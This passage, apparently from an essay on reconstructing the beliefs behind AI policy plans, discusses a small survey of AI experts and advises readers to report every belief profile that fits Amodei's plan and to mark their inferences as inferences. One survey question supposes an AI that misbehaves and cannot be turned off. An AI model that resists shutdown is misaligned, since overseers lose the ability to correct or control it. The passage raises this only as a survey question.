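The sample was small and unrepresentative. About 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and only 87 reached the final third of the survey. Roughly ten were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship that funded the study. The figures are too uncertain to use as likelihood ratios for AI experts in general. The method would still work on a larger sample, especially with questions such as "If you became convinced that we couldn't turn off a misbehaving AI, when would you want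 AGI?"

### Reporting what a plan reveals

A reader who has reconstructed a plan should report every belief profile that fits it reasonably well, not only the most likely one. For Amodei's three steps, the reader should include both Laura and Martin, then explain that his stated reasons fit Laura better. The reader should also say what remains unknown, such as how likely Amodei thinks a catastrophe is at the present pace. If he later recommends something that only Martin would want, the reader can return to Martin's profile instead of accusing Amodei of inconsistency.

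Readers should also say which of their claims are inferences. "Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk" reports what he wrote, but "Amodei would stop asking for limits if AI progress slowed sharply" is a guess about his crux, and a reader who makes it should give the reason and say what would count against it. Lifland does this well when he writes that Amodei "appears to think" a domestic slowdown might be enough and adds that Amodei doesn't explicitly say so. His readers can then judge how well a few mentions of China support the inference.

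Where possible, a reader should ask the author questions that each change one condition. One could ask Amodei whether he would still want a slowdown if AI stopped speeding up AI research and, separately, if China fell five years behind. One could also ask what test result would persuade Anthropic to stop. If he would still want a slowdown without the faster research, the acceleration wouldn't be his crux, and the guess above would be wrong.
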